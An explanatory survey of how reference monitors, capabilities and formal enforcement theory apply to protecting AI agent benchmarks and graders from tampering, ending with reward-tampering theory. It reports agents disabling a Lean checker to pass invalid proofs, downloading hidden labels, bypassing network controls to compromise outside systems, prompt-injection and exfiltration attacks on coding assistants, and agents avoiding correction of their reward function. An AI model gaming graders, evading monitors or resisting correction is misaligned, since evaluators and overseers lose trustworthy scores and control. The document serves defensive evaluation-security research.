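# Reference Monitors and the Protection of AI Agent Evaluations from Tampering

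## Reference monitors, capabilities and the scoring of AI agents

A reference monitor is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource, such as a file or a region of memory, and allows or refuses it. The idea became a design goal in 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though one of them might run a hostile program on it. The goal included three requirements. The mechanism must check every access, which security engineers call complete mediation. It must be tamperproof, meaning that the programs it checks cannot alter it or its rules. It must also be verifiable, meaning that it is small and clear enough for people to analyse and test completely.

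An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to work on a task, repeatedly running commands, editing files and reading the results. Developers measure agents with benchmarks, which are collections of automatically scored tasks, and train them on rewards from similar scoring programs. An agent that can run code may therefore raise its score without doing the task, by altering the tests, the scoring program or the record of its run. The problem became pressing in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations bypassed network controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, *Who Grades the Agent?*, 2026). Security engineers have dealt with hostile programs for half a century, but it is not obvious how much of their practice carries over, because a scoring program usually has to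 accept and run the untrusted agent's work.

### The malicious user

The *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the findings of a panel that the Air Force had asked for a research plan. Until then the Air Force had mostly relied on external protections (physical barriers, procedures and secure communications) and had cleared everyone with access to the level of the most secret file. That was expensive, and it stopped working once an uncleared person had a terminal. The study describes a "malicious user" who has legitimate access and writes programs to subvert the operating system, on which all the protection depends. Commercial systems offered little resistance because their designers had built the controls to contain accidents.

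Two of the panel's observations would apply to a benchmark today. The first was that engineers had little chance of making a system secure later if its original designers had ignored security. The second was that attempts to break into a system could not show that it was secure. "Tiger teams", groups of experts whose job was to penetrate a system, had so far always succeeded, but Anderson pointed out that a failure would have reflected only the skill of that team.

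The panel's alternative starts from a simple vocabulary. A subject is anything that acts, such as a user or a running program. An object is anything a subject can act on: data, programs, devices, memory, and also other subjects, since one program may be able to stop another. An access matrix gives each subject a row and each object a column, and each cell lists what that subject may do to that object, for instance read, write or execute. The reference monitor consults these rules at every reference. (Anderson kept "reference monitor" for the concept and called the working hardware and software a "reference validation mechanism"; later writers mostly use the first name for both.)

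Complete mediation fails when a website requires a password on its front page but serves an invoice to anyone who types the invoice's address directly. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) of a less visible failure, in which a system reuses an earlier approval to save time and continues to grant a user access after the owner has withdrawn it.

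A parental-control program fails the tamperproof requirement if it keeps its list of blocked sites in a file the child's account can edit. The check runs every time but is worthless, because the child can change the list. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, describes a real failure of this kind. In an attack on ChatGPT's desktop app, text from an untrusted document planted instructions in the app's stored memories, which should have held only the user's own preferences.

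A failure of verifiability is harder to notice. A company's mail server may have several hundred filtering rules, written by many administrators over ten years, and no one can tell whether some combination lets a forbidden message through. Anderson wrote that the mechanism must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", and that there must be assurance that the tests are complete. Otherwise, no one has grounds to believe that the mechanism meets the other two requirements.

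Anderson applied these ideas to the Honeywell HIS 635 computer and its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory, which is a form of reference monitoring. But programs called on the supervisor, the privileged core of the operating system, for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the register's check suspended, so mediation was incomplete. If the supervisor is counted as the monitor, then the monitor and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse in full. Anderson's only comment on self-protection was that several attempts to penetrate the system had succeeded.

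The reference monitor concept assumes that the system identifies users correctly, that nobody steals the disks, that communication lines are secure and that the hardware works. Even then, a mechanism that can only watch requests and allow or refuse them cannot enforce some rules.

### What one has to trust, and how to keep it small

Anderson reasoned that if a system suspends its checks for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamperproof and open to full analysis. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for all the hardware and software whose failure would break the protection. "Trusted" means only that the defender has to rely on these components, so a smaller base is better.

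*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host operating system, the sandbox (the closed-off environment in which the agent works), the policy and the reference monitor in the trusted computing base for AI agents. The monitor may consist of several pieces, such as a network proxy and a tool gateway, provided that together they see every security-relevant action before it happens and nothing can bypass them. The model is outside the trusted computing base, and the paper treats it as an operating system treats a user's process, making no assumption about whether it is well behaved.

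Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), doubt that anyone can build provable defences by having a well-trained model do the checking. If a monitor correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can search for the other 1%, and nobody can prove that a language model will always apply a policy. A rule in the agent's instructions is weaker still. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of agents as operating systems, explains that the rule reaches the model in the same stream of text as the untrusted data it should control, so the data can override it. By that argument, an evaluation that relies on the instruction "do not modify the tests" has no reference monitor protecting those tests.

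Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles for protection mechanisms because no one knew how to build a large system without flaws. They meant the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Three of them recur wherever people try to protect a grader.

*Economy of mechanism* is the principle that a design should be as small and simple as possible. Normal use reveals ordinary bugs but not unwanted access paths, because ordinary users never try them. Finding them requires reading the code line by line, which works only if there is little code.

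*Fail-safe defaults* means denying access unless it is explicitly permitted. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because a legitimate user who is wrongly locked out will complain, whereas a gap in a list of prohibitions may let someone in unnoticed for years. The equivalent in scoring is to fail closed, which means counting a crash, a timeout or malformed output as a failure.

Under *least privilege*, every program gets only the access its job requires. An agent rarely needs every command with unrestricted arguments at all times. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a failure to apply this principle in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but it exempted a common network utility, and an attack used that utility to leak secrets from a developer's machine.

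Privilege separation applies least privilege within a single system by splitting it into components that each have only the access they need. The term is easily confused with "separation of privilege", which, like least privilege, is one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles. Separation of privilege requires two keys, held by different people, to open a lock, as with a bank safe-deposit box.

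### Capabilities and the confused deputy

A computer can store an access matrix by column or by row. If it stores each column with its object, every file has an access control list of the users who may open it. If it stores each row with its subject, every program has a list of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants a specific right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder compared it to a ticket. The system grants that right to any program that presents the capability, without checking the program's identity.

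Textbooks long treated access control lists and capabilities as the same information in a different order. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), objected that this holds only for an access matrix that doesn't change, because the two kinds of system have different rules for changing it. In a list-based system, a program refers to a file by a name that any program can use, and the right to open the file is stored separately. In a capability system, a single reference can both identify the file and grant the right to open it. Lists also tend to give all programs under a user account the same rights, because an administrator has to know the names on the lists, whereas a capability system can give each running program its own rights. If rights can pass only along existing connections, two programs with no path between them cannot give each other rights. Rajani, Garg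 and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), later proved in a formal model that access control differs fundamentally from object capabilities, in which a capability is a reference to a software object.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the accident usually cited in favor of capabilities. It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold computing time in the 1970s. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, was stored in a system directory and kept usage statistics in a file there. To let it write that file, the staff gave it permission to write anywhere in the directory. Users could also tell the compiler where to put optional debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the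 debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The access rules had worked as written. The user had no right to overwrite the file, but the compiler did, and it used its own authority on the user's behalf. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user and the directory permission, which it could not keep apart. The compiler could not refuse all file names in that directory, because some users had legitimate reasons to use it, and a list of sensitive files would need updating forever. The staff added a system call for choosing between the two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen logical operators, which illustrates how an access rule can become too complex to verify.

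Capabilities prevent this form of the problem. The compiler holds one token for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for the debugging output. A user without rights to the billing file has no token for that file to give. Unix file descriptors, the numbered handles that programs receive when they open files, are similar. The University of Texas lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* propose that a separate launcher with few rights open the debugging file and pass the compiler only the handle. The compiler cannot get another file's handle by guessing. Hardy cautioned, however, that some systems that added capabilities to traditional permissions had suffered more from the combined drawbacks than they had gained.

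### One coding task from instruction to score

Houlamy and colleagues take their running example from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering jobs in software repositories. The agent must extend the interpreter for ABS, a small scripting language, so that a user can take every second letter of a string. The interpreter is the program that executes ABS code. Given "abcdef", the new feature must return "ace". The evaluation harness is the software that gives the agent this task, runs the agent, collects its work and has that work scored.

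The work takes place in the agent environment, usually a container (an isolated compartment of an operating system), which holds the instruction, the interpreter's source code and the usual tools. The agent edits the code, builds the interpreter and tests it on expressions of its own, but these tests do not count toward the score. When the agent stops, the evaluation harness collects its changes. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di et al., 2026) calls this step the handoff and argues that the agent's work should pass to the scoring side only then, as a declared set of files.

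The scoring side includes the tests and the hidden data, which consists of expected answers and unreleased test cases that the agent is not meant to see. The string "ace" is hidden data. An agent that found it could write it into the interpreter without implementing anything. A test program feeds expressions to the modified interpreter, and the grader is the part of the evaluation harness that uses the outcome to decide whether the work passes. Papers also call the grader a verifier, scorer or oracle. In many benchmarks it only reads the test program's report.

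The score then travels along the reward channel to a leaderboard, a training process or the agent itself. This last step is easy to neglect. *sudo L7* (2026), a current benchmark for coding agents, takes the grade from the grader's own output rather than from a file the agent could have changed, checks the grader's program file against a fingerprint of the official release, and stops any processes the agent has left running. Logs of the run also need care because they are evidence for anyone who later doubts a score, and they may reveal protected material if they reach the agent or a later run. Zheng and colleagues therefore follow each evaluation past the score to the release of logs and feedback and the reset before the next run.

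All this would be ordinary access control if the grader could always score the work without running it. In one task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the agent has to find the winning moves in a chess position, and the grader can compare its answer file with the correct moves. Most coding tasks require running the agent's code. In the ABS task, for example, the grader has to build and run the new interpreter to check what it returns. The agent has stopped by then, but its code can still do whatever the environment permits, such as reporting false results, changing the tests or interfering with the program that collects the output. DeepSWE runs its tests in a separate environment, which is a real improvement on using the one where the agent worked. However, it applies the agent's changes there first, so every file the agent added is present when the tests run.

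Building and grading an agent's code outside its sandbox shifts the risk without removing it. *Avalon-M1* (2026), an account of reinforcement learning for groups of agents, describes this tradeoff. Its agents have administrator rights inside a sandbox and can rewrite almost any file in it, including compilers, system libraries and the component that runs commands, so the developers trust nothing there and keep the reference answers on a server outside. Building and grading on that server would make tampering in the sandbox irrelevant, but it would also run agent-controlled code next to the answers, with network access, on a machine that every session shares. Failing closed also needs careful design, because if a broken safeguard merely raised an error, an agent could break it on purpose and the session would abort without a grade.

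A grader in this position resembles Hardy's compiler, as Zheng and colleagues point out, because it has the authority to issue a verdict and works on material from a party that lacks that authority. In one run from Terminal-Bench 3, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose checker accepts only valid proofs. A separate grader rebuilt the project from scratch, as it should, but the submission included a setting that switched off part of the checker. The grader applied that setting with its own authority, and an invalid proof earned full marks without the agent ever touching the grader's environment.

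### Tampering and weak tests

The Lean case is an example of tampering, which means changing or forging the tests, the verdict, the score or the records. A weak test can produce a wrong score without tampering, because it accepts work that does not do the task. If the ABS tests tried only "abcdef", for example, an interpreter with that one answer built in would pass even though every component had worked as designed. An honest but mistaken solution can also pass a weak test.

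*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts known cases of unearned scores into eight classes of flaw. Weak string matching and gaps in the evaluation logic concern what a test accepts. The other classes concern missing isolation, answers within the agent's reach, excessive permissions, and graders that execute or trust what the agent supplies. A reference monitor can help with these other classes, but not with weak tests, which an agent can pass without any forbidden access. Houlamy and colleagues therefore leave weak tests to the task's author, and observe that a grader that checks only the result cannot distinguish such a pass from an intended solution.

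Copied answers don't fit neatly under either heading. In another Terminal-Bench 3 run that Zheng and colleagues describe, the agent had to work out which customer records belonged together. It found the task's public repository online, downloaded the hidden labels and submitted groupings derived from them. It forged nothing, and the tests correctly compared its file with the right answers. In a second run on the same task, the agent did the work honestly and received the same reward. Once someone has published hidden data, access rules have to cover the network as well, and an agent may also have seen the data in training.

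So when an agent passes without doing the task, the pass alone is not evidence against a protection mechanism. Evaluators first have to establish whether the agent altered the scoring, obtained the answers or satisfied a poor test, because access control could have prevented only the first two. The table applies the 1972 terms to both settings.

| | Shared computer, 1972 | Scoring of a coding agent |
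|---|---|---|
| Subject | A user's program, possibly hostile | The agent while it works, then the code it submitted |
| Objects to protect | Other users' data and programs, devices, the operating system | Tests, hidden data, grader, logs, the score in the reward channel |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every reference to memory, files and devices | Every path from the agent's work to the score passes a check, including added files, leftover processes and test output |
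| Tamperproof | User programs cannot alter the monitor or the access matrix | Neither the agent nor its code can change the tests, the grader, its settings or the stored score |
| Verifiable | People can analyse and test the whole monitor | People can analyse and test everything that decides the verdict, including any tool whose report the grader accepts |
| Trusted computing base | Hardware and the security core of the operating system | Host system, isolation mechanism, grader, and the software that moves work and scores between them |
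| Outside its reach | Stolen disks, false identities, faulty hardware | Weak tests, answers already public or learned in training |

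## Theory: which rules a reference monitor can enforce

Even a reference monitor that met all three of Anderson's requirements could enforce only some of the rules that matter to an evaluator. Computer scientists worked out the main limits between 1976 and 2005, and several groups applied their results to AI agents in 2026.

### Rules a monitor can enforce by stopping the run

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies mechanisms that monitor a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break a rule. Reference monitors and firewalls both work this way. Such a mechanism can base its decisions only on what the program has done and what it is about to do. This restricts the rules it can enforce, because it has no information about what the program will do later or would have done in a different run.

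Schneider showed that an enforceable rule must meet three conditions. It must judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs. If it condemns the beginning of a run, it must also condemn every continuation, because the monitor has to stop the program at that point and cannot wait to see whether matters improve. Finally, it must condemn any bad run after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which means, informally, that nothing bad ever happens. If σ is a run, σ[..i] its first i steps and P(σ) the statement that the run obeys the rule, then P is a safety property when

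¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃i ∀τ ¬P(σ[..i]τ)

In words, every run that breaks the rule has a finite beginning that no continuation τ can put right.

"The agent never writes to the test files" is a safety property because a violation happens at one identifiable step, the write, and restoring the file afterwards does not undo the violation. A monitor can enforce this rule by refusing the write.

"The work does what the author meant" is not a safety property, because an agent can still correct work that falls short of it. Halfway through the ABS task, for example, the interpreter still fails on "abcdef", but the agent may fix it with the next edit. A monitor that stopped the run there would fail every honest agent. The author's intent is also absent from the sequence of file writes and commands that a monitor observes.

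Evaluators therefore enforce a substitute, such as "the grader must not release a pass until every test has succeeded". This is a safety property, because releasing a pass before then is a definite event. But the rule depends on the tests, so it doesn't help when the tests are weak.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's result to gates that approve or block an AI agent's tool calls under rules that depend on a judgement of this sort. If a gate received correct answers to questions such as "does this email contain personal data?", it could enforce safety properties that depend on them. In practice, a fallible judge supplies the answers. For any given rate of missed violations, there is then a lowest achievable rate of wrongly blocked actions, and no combination of judges using the same information can go below it. By the same reasoning, if a test suite passes too much bad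 work, reprocessing its results can help only up to a point. Beyond that, the evaluator has to add informative tests or reject more good work. Ray's result also assumes that the gate's decisions do not influence its later inputs. Training an agent on a grader's verdicts breaks that assumption, so error rates measured before training may not hold afterwards.

Schneider's conditions also exclude some familiar security goals. An evaluator might want the hidden data to have no influence on the submitted work. But if the interpreter returns "ace", the agent may have implemented the feature or copied the answer, and the difference depends on what it would have submitted if the hidden answer had been different. The rule compares runs, so it fails the first condition. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as that the agent never opens the answer file. Schneider's example forbids a program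 to send any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and refuses every message in the second. This stops leaks by message, but it also blocks every harmless message sent after a harmless read. At the extreme, a monitor could satisfy any safety property by forbidding everything.

The rule "every run eventually receives a verdict" fails for a different reason, because a verdict may still come however long the agent has waited. With a deadline of ten minutes, the rule becomes a safety property, but a monitor that can only stop programs still cannot enforce it, because stopping a program does not keep the deadline from passing. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. An evaluation harness can meet the deadline by failing closed when it arrives,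 which requires a component that can issue verdicts as well as stop programs.

All of this assumes complete mediation and a monitor that the program cannot alter. Schneider adds that someone has to connect the terms of the rule to the real system. "No message after a file read" works only if the definition of "message" covers every way of sending one, including ways "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The rule about test files must likewise account for every way a test file can change.

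### Monitors that hold actions back

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker modelled monitors that can not only stop a program but also suppress an action and insert it later. Such a monitor reports each request to the program as successful but holds the requests back, then carries them out once the sequence has become acceptable, much as databases treat transactions.

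A leaderboard might require, for example, that every published score come with the complete log of its run. If the software normally sends the score first and the log a moment later, the rule is broken until the log arrives. A monitor that can only allow or refuse actions must either release the score and risk that the log never arrives, or block a sequence that would have satisfied the rule. A monitor that can hold actions keeps the score until the log is complete and then releases both. Ray gives an equivalent example, a rule that a confirmation must follow every payment, and proves that a gate that decides before each irreversible action cannot enforce that rule.

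Ligatti and colleagues require an enforcement mechanism to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't change runs that already obey the rule. By this standard, monitors that can only stop a program enforce exactly the safety properties that a computer can check and that allow a program to do nothing. Monitors that hold actions can also enforce renewal properties. An endless run satisfies a renewal property if and only if infinitely many of its finite beginnings do, which means that the run keeps returning to an acceptable state. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so is any rule that divides a run into transactions.

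A monitor still cannot enforce some rules, such as the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program that always opens a new resource before closing the last one may obey this rule by closing each in turn. But the resources are never all closed at once, so the monitor can never safely release the actions it has held.

Holding also works only for actions whose effects can wait. If a program needs the reply to an email before it can continue, the monitor cannot hold the email, because no reply will come until it is sent. Actions that depend on the time may have a different effect if the monitor releases them later. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that holds coding agents' actions but must immediately allow or block any network request whose response the agent needs. Collecting an agent's files is better suited to holding, because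 nothing outside the evaluation depends on them until the grader runs.

### Whether a right can ever leak

An access matrix can change during a run as owners grant rights to others and programs create files and start other programs. An evaluator may want to know in advance whether some chain of permitted steps could give the agent write access to the tests. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved that no general procedure can answer such questions.

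Their model consists of an access matrix and a finite list of commands. A command first checks that certain rights are present in certain cells, then performs simple operations that can enter or delete a right and create or destroy a subject or object. For example, a command might check that one process owns a file and then enter "read" in another process's cell for that file. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that did not contain it before.

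The proof uses such a system to imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each subject represents one cell of the tape and owns the subject for the next cell. A right that the subject has to itself represents the symbol in its cell, and the subject at the reading head has another right that represents the machine's current state. The commands reproduce the machine's moves, and one of them creates a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape. The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No procedure can decide for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so none can decide for every protection system whether a right will leak.

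The imitation works only if commands can keep creating new subjects without limit. If no command can create anything, the matrix keeps its size and has only finitely many possible contents, so a computer could in principle try them all, though this may be impractical. A matrix with three subjects, ten objects and three rights has 90 yes-or-no entries, which allow 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷, possible contents. Harrison and colleagues proved that even this restricted problem is complete for polynomial space, and noted that it probably requires exponential time.

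They also found a procedure for systems in which each command performs a single operation. Such a command cannot both create an object and give someone a right to it, so new objects are of little use for building a leak, and the shortest leak has a bounded length. They thought this class too limited to be realistic. In the same year, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in which the question can be settled in time proportional to the system's size.

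Harrison and colleagues thought their theorem should not discourage people who verify operating systems, but would limit them to restricted or individual cases. An evaluation harness can be such a case. If its designers fix the accounts and files before the run, and no command can enter a "write" right in the column for the tests, then that right cannot leak, and anyone can confirm this by reading the list of commands. The drawback is that the agent cannot share or delegate access in ways the designers did not foresee.

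An analysis of leaks does not detect every problem, however. It would have found nothing wrong when Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file, because no right leaked. It would also miss a grader that misuses its authority on behalf of a submission.

### The seL4 proofs

Anderson's Honeywell system was far too large to verify. seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system core reduced to a few essential functions, and it comes closest of any real software to meeting the verifiability requirement. Klein and colleagues (2009) reported what was, to their knowledge, the first formal proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel is functionally correct, meaning that its code always behaves as its specification describes.

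The seL4 project has since extended the proofs. For some configurations, they now cover the binary code that the processor runs, so users need not trust the compiler. They also show that the specification implies security properties, including integrity, which means that a program running on the kernel cannot modify data without authorisation. An evaluator would want this guarantee to keep an agent's code from tampering with the tests.

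*Proof Statistics*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, gives the size of the kernel and its proof when the proof was first completed in 2009. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and took 200,000 lines of proof script, or about 27 for each line of verified code. By 2015, all seL4-related proof files totaled around 500,000 lines. People wrote the original proof by hand, and a computer checked it. That much work is practical for a kernel that rarely changes, but much less so for a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, each with its own grader.

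The project reports that no one has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, despite continual testing and more than a decade of use, or an integrity defect since the integrity proofs. Developers did find defects in configurations that the proofs do not cover, such as those for several processor cores and for one type of hardware virtualisation. Even in verified configurations, they found small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out.

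seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it. The proofs take for granted the hand-written assembly code, the management of the processor's caches and about 1,200 lines of boot code. They also assume that devices able to write directly to memory are either absent or well behaved, since such a device could overwrite the kernel. One further assumption, that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can escape, affects only the proof of confidentiality, and the developers know it to be false because the model leaves out timing.

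Integrity also depends on the system's configuration, because components that should be isolated must not have write access to each other. This matters for graders such as DeepSWE's, which applies the agent's changes to the environment where it then runs the tests. If the agent's code and the tests shared a component, even a perfect kernel would let the code change the tests, because the configuration would have authorised it. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

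### A guarantee for any behaviour of the model

seL4 protects programs from one another and has nothing specific to do with AI. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, prove a theorem about agents that makes no assumption about the model's behaviour. Their setting is security testing, in which a firm wants an agent to attack a client's systems and no one else's. In their main example, the agent may send up to 10,000 requests to subdomains of example.com. It may use only GET and HEAD, the web's methods for retrieving data, and may report only to the operator's dashboard.

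A contract C states these limits, and a monitor keeps a history of the actions it has allowed. It allows a new action only if five conditions hold:

- the target is in scope;
- the contract allows this kind of action;
- the contract does not specifically forbid it;
- the action and the history together stay within the budget;
- every declared disclosure goes to an approved destination.

Let P be any finite sequence of actions that the agent proposes, and Run_C(P) the sequence that the monitor lets through. The theorem states that Run_C(P) satisfies the contract C for every P. The proof is by induction. An empty history satisfies the contract. At each later step, the monitor either refuses the action, which leaves a compliant history unchanged, or adds an action that has just passed all five checks. Because P can be any sequence, the theorem holds whether the model is honest, deceptive or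 under an attacker's control. In the example, a permitted address redirects the agent to a different domain, and the monitor refuses the next request because its target is out of scope. The proof checker Lean has confirmed the formal version of the theorem.

David and colleagues show why an alternative, inspecting a tool before the agent may use it, cannot work in general. Someone can write a tool that simulates an arbitrary computation and attempts a forbidden action only if the computation ends, so a perfect inspector would have to solve the same unsolvable problem as in the 1976 proof. An inspector that must never miss a forbidden action will therefore reject some harmless tools. The monitor avoids this problem by checking actions only when they are attempted.

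The theorem is close to true by construction, since a filter that admits only compliant actions produces compliant histories. Its practical value therefore depends almost entirely on whether the model's list of actions matches what happens on the machine. David and colleagues' Effect Observability Assumption requires every real effect to correspond to an event in the model, and the monitor to handle that event before the effect occurs. Whoever deploys the system must ensure that the software describes each effect correctly, that nothing proceeds after a refusal, and that each event declares the disclosures the policy should cover. Lean checks none of this, and the paper offers no implementation or measurements.

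These obligations are hard to meet even in the paper's simple example. A monitor in the operating system's kernel can detect that the agent has opened an encrypted connection, but not whether the agent sends a GET request or one that changes data. Enforcing the contract therefore requires a proxy or tool wrapper that reads each request before encryption. The theorem does not apply if any tool can reach the network without going through that proxy or wrapper. The guarantee also does not cover the content of permitted messages, signals hidden in their timing, the agent's intent, or mistakes in the contract.

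### Where the trust goes in a grader

An evaluator could write a contract of this kind for the ABS task that lets the agent edit the interpreter's source code, forbids writes to the test directory and blocks the network. Given the assumption, the model could not then write to the tests, whatever it did, provided the monitor recognises those files under every name the system has for them.

The unearned scores that Zheng and colleagues describe are harder to prevent. A contract that limited network access to a few approved addresses would have stopped the agent that downloaded hidden labels, but would also have blocked legitimate research on other sites. It would not have stopped the agent whose submission included a setting that weakened the Lean checker. David and colleagues' model describes a file action by its path and by whether the agent reads, writes or executes the file, but leaves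 out the content, so the setting would appear as an ordinary write in the project folder. The agent would satisfy the contract, and its invalid proof would still earn full marks. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to forbid or reset that file, and so would need to know beforehand that the grader uses it.

Running the submission raises another difficulty because the model identifies a program by a fingerprint of its code. Each interpreter built from an agent's changes has a new fingerprint, which an evaluator cannot list in advance. The contract therefore has to admit unknown programs, and a monitor must control what they do while the tests run. If the interpreter prints false results through a channel it is allowed to use, the theorem does not cover this, because it is again a matter of content.

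Other formal work on agents depends on similar conditions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) can guarantee safety against every agent only if its model covers every change an agent could cause and the agent has no other way to act. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) proves properties of its security policies in Lean, but the protection holds only as far as its software correctly translates system calls into the actions that the policies refer to. Its trusted computing base includes that translation software, the host's kernel, the tracing layer, the file-system overlay, the network proxy, and Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime. Hempel and colleagues guarantee that nothing leaves the agent's environment until the monitor releases it, but not that the monitor releases the right things.

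With these proofs, an evaluator relies on the mediation layer rather than the model. This helps because people can read and test a monitor, and it need not change when a developer trains a new model. No one can offer comparable assurance about the model's behaviour. But seL4's defects all lay outside the verified code, and an agent looking for a way around a proved monitor would have most reason to search outside the verified code too. In an evaluation harness, that means the software that turns the agent's actions into events, and every setting that the grader accepts from the submission.

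## Theory: why an agent might tamper with its reward

How hard an agent searches for gaps in a monitor depends partly on its training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. A small body of formal work examines when such a program would gain by tampering with the source of its rewards if it had access to that source.

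### The reward function and its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes reward function tampering from input tampering. The reward function is the program that converts information about the world into a reward. An agent tampers with it by changing its code or by interfering with the human feedback that shapes it. In input tampering, the agent leaves the program unchanged but gives it false information. For example, a self-driving car could exploit a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived. In the ABS task, passing a weak test would be neither kind of tampering, but rewriting the tests would be reward function tampering, and forging the test report that the grader reads would be input tampering.

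Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. The definition implies nothing about feelings or conscious plans.

Their running example is a grid of squares on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. The reward at time t is

R_t = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in goal area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in goal area)

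Each reward parameter Θ is either +1 or −1, and the agent can flip it by standing on a particular square. At the start, the parameters wrongly reward rocks and penalise diamonds. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects them. An ordinary learner gets the most reward by setting both parameters to +1 and collecting both rocks and diamonds.

A causal influence diagram shows where this incentive comes from. It has a node for each of the agent's decisions, each reward and each other relevant variable, and its arrows show what can affect what. In the example, two paths lead from the first action, A₁, to the next reward, R₂. The user intends the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂, where S₂ is the new position of the rocks and diamonds. The other path is A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, where Θ₂ is the settings of the reward function. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence a variable only if the variable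 lies on a path from one of its decisions to a reward. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only a possible effect.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

Current-reward-function optimisation removes the route through Θ. At time k, an ordinary learner picks actions to maximise the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), so each future state is scored by the reward function in place at that time. The modified agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) instead. It simulates possible futures and scores them all with its current reward function. Flipping a setting no longer helps, because the change happens after time k and doesn't affect the scoring.

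However, if the agent's reward function changes, its later actions will follow the new function, and they may be a waste when judged by the present one. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its present reward function. In the example, it avoids the user so that nobody corrects the settings, and it keeps gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe a version that plans as if its present function would govern all its later actions. That version neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

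The result for this version assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and that the reward depends only on the state of the world. The first assumption can easily fail in software. For example, if one configuration file controls both the tests and the program under test, an agent may have a reason to edit it that is unrelated to the score.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter ran an experiment on a similar grid, where the agent could change the rules by pushing a word. The ordinary learner soon tampered, but the modified agent did not. The ordinary learner collected more reward but was much worse at collecting diamonds, so a leaderboard that recorded only reward would have wrongly ranked it above the modified agent.

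Current-reward-function optimisation does not prevent input tampering. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own observations, and an unchanged reward function counts them. Everitt and colleagues suggest computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its raw observations, since an agent that has faked a diamond can still believe that no diamond is there. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

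### The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent cannot tell from its observations whether a reward stands for something in the world or is itself the thing to obtain. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrated this with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between zero and one. A camera reads the display and sends the number to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far: the reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, and the reward will match the number on the paper. From then on, the best way to earn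 reward is to control what the camera sees and keep people from interfering.

The argument depends on six assumptions. In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen considers how each might fail. The podcast's hosts raised further doubts.

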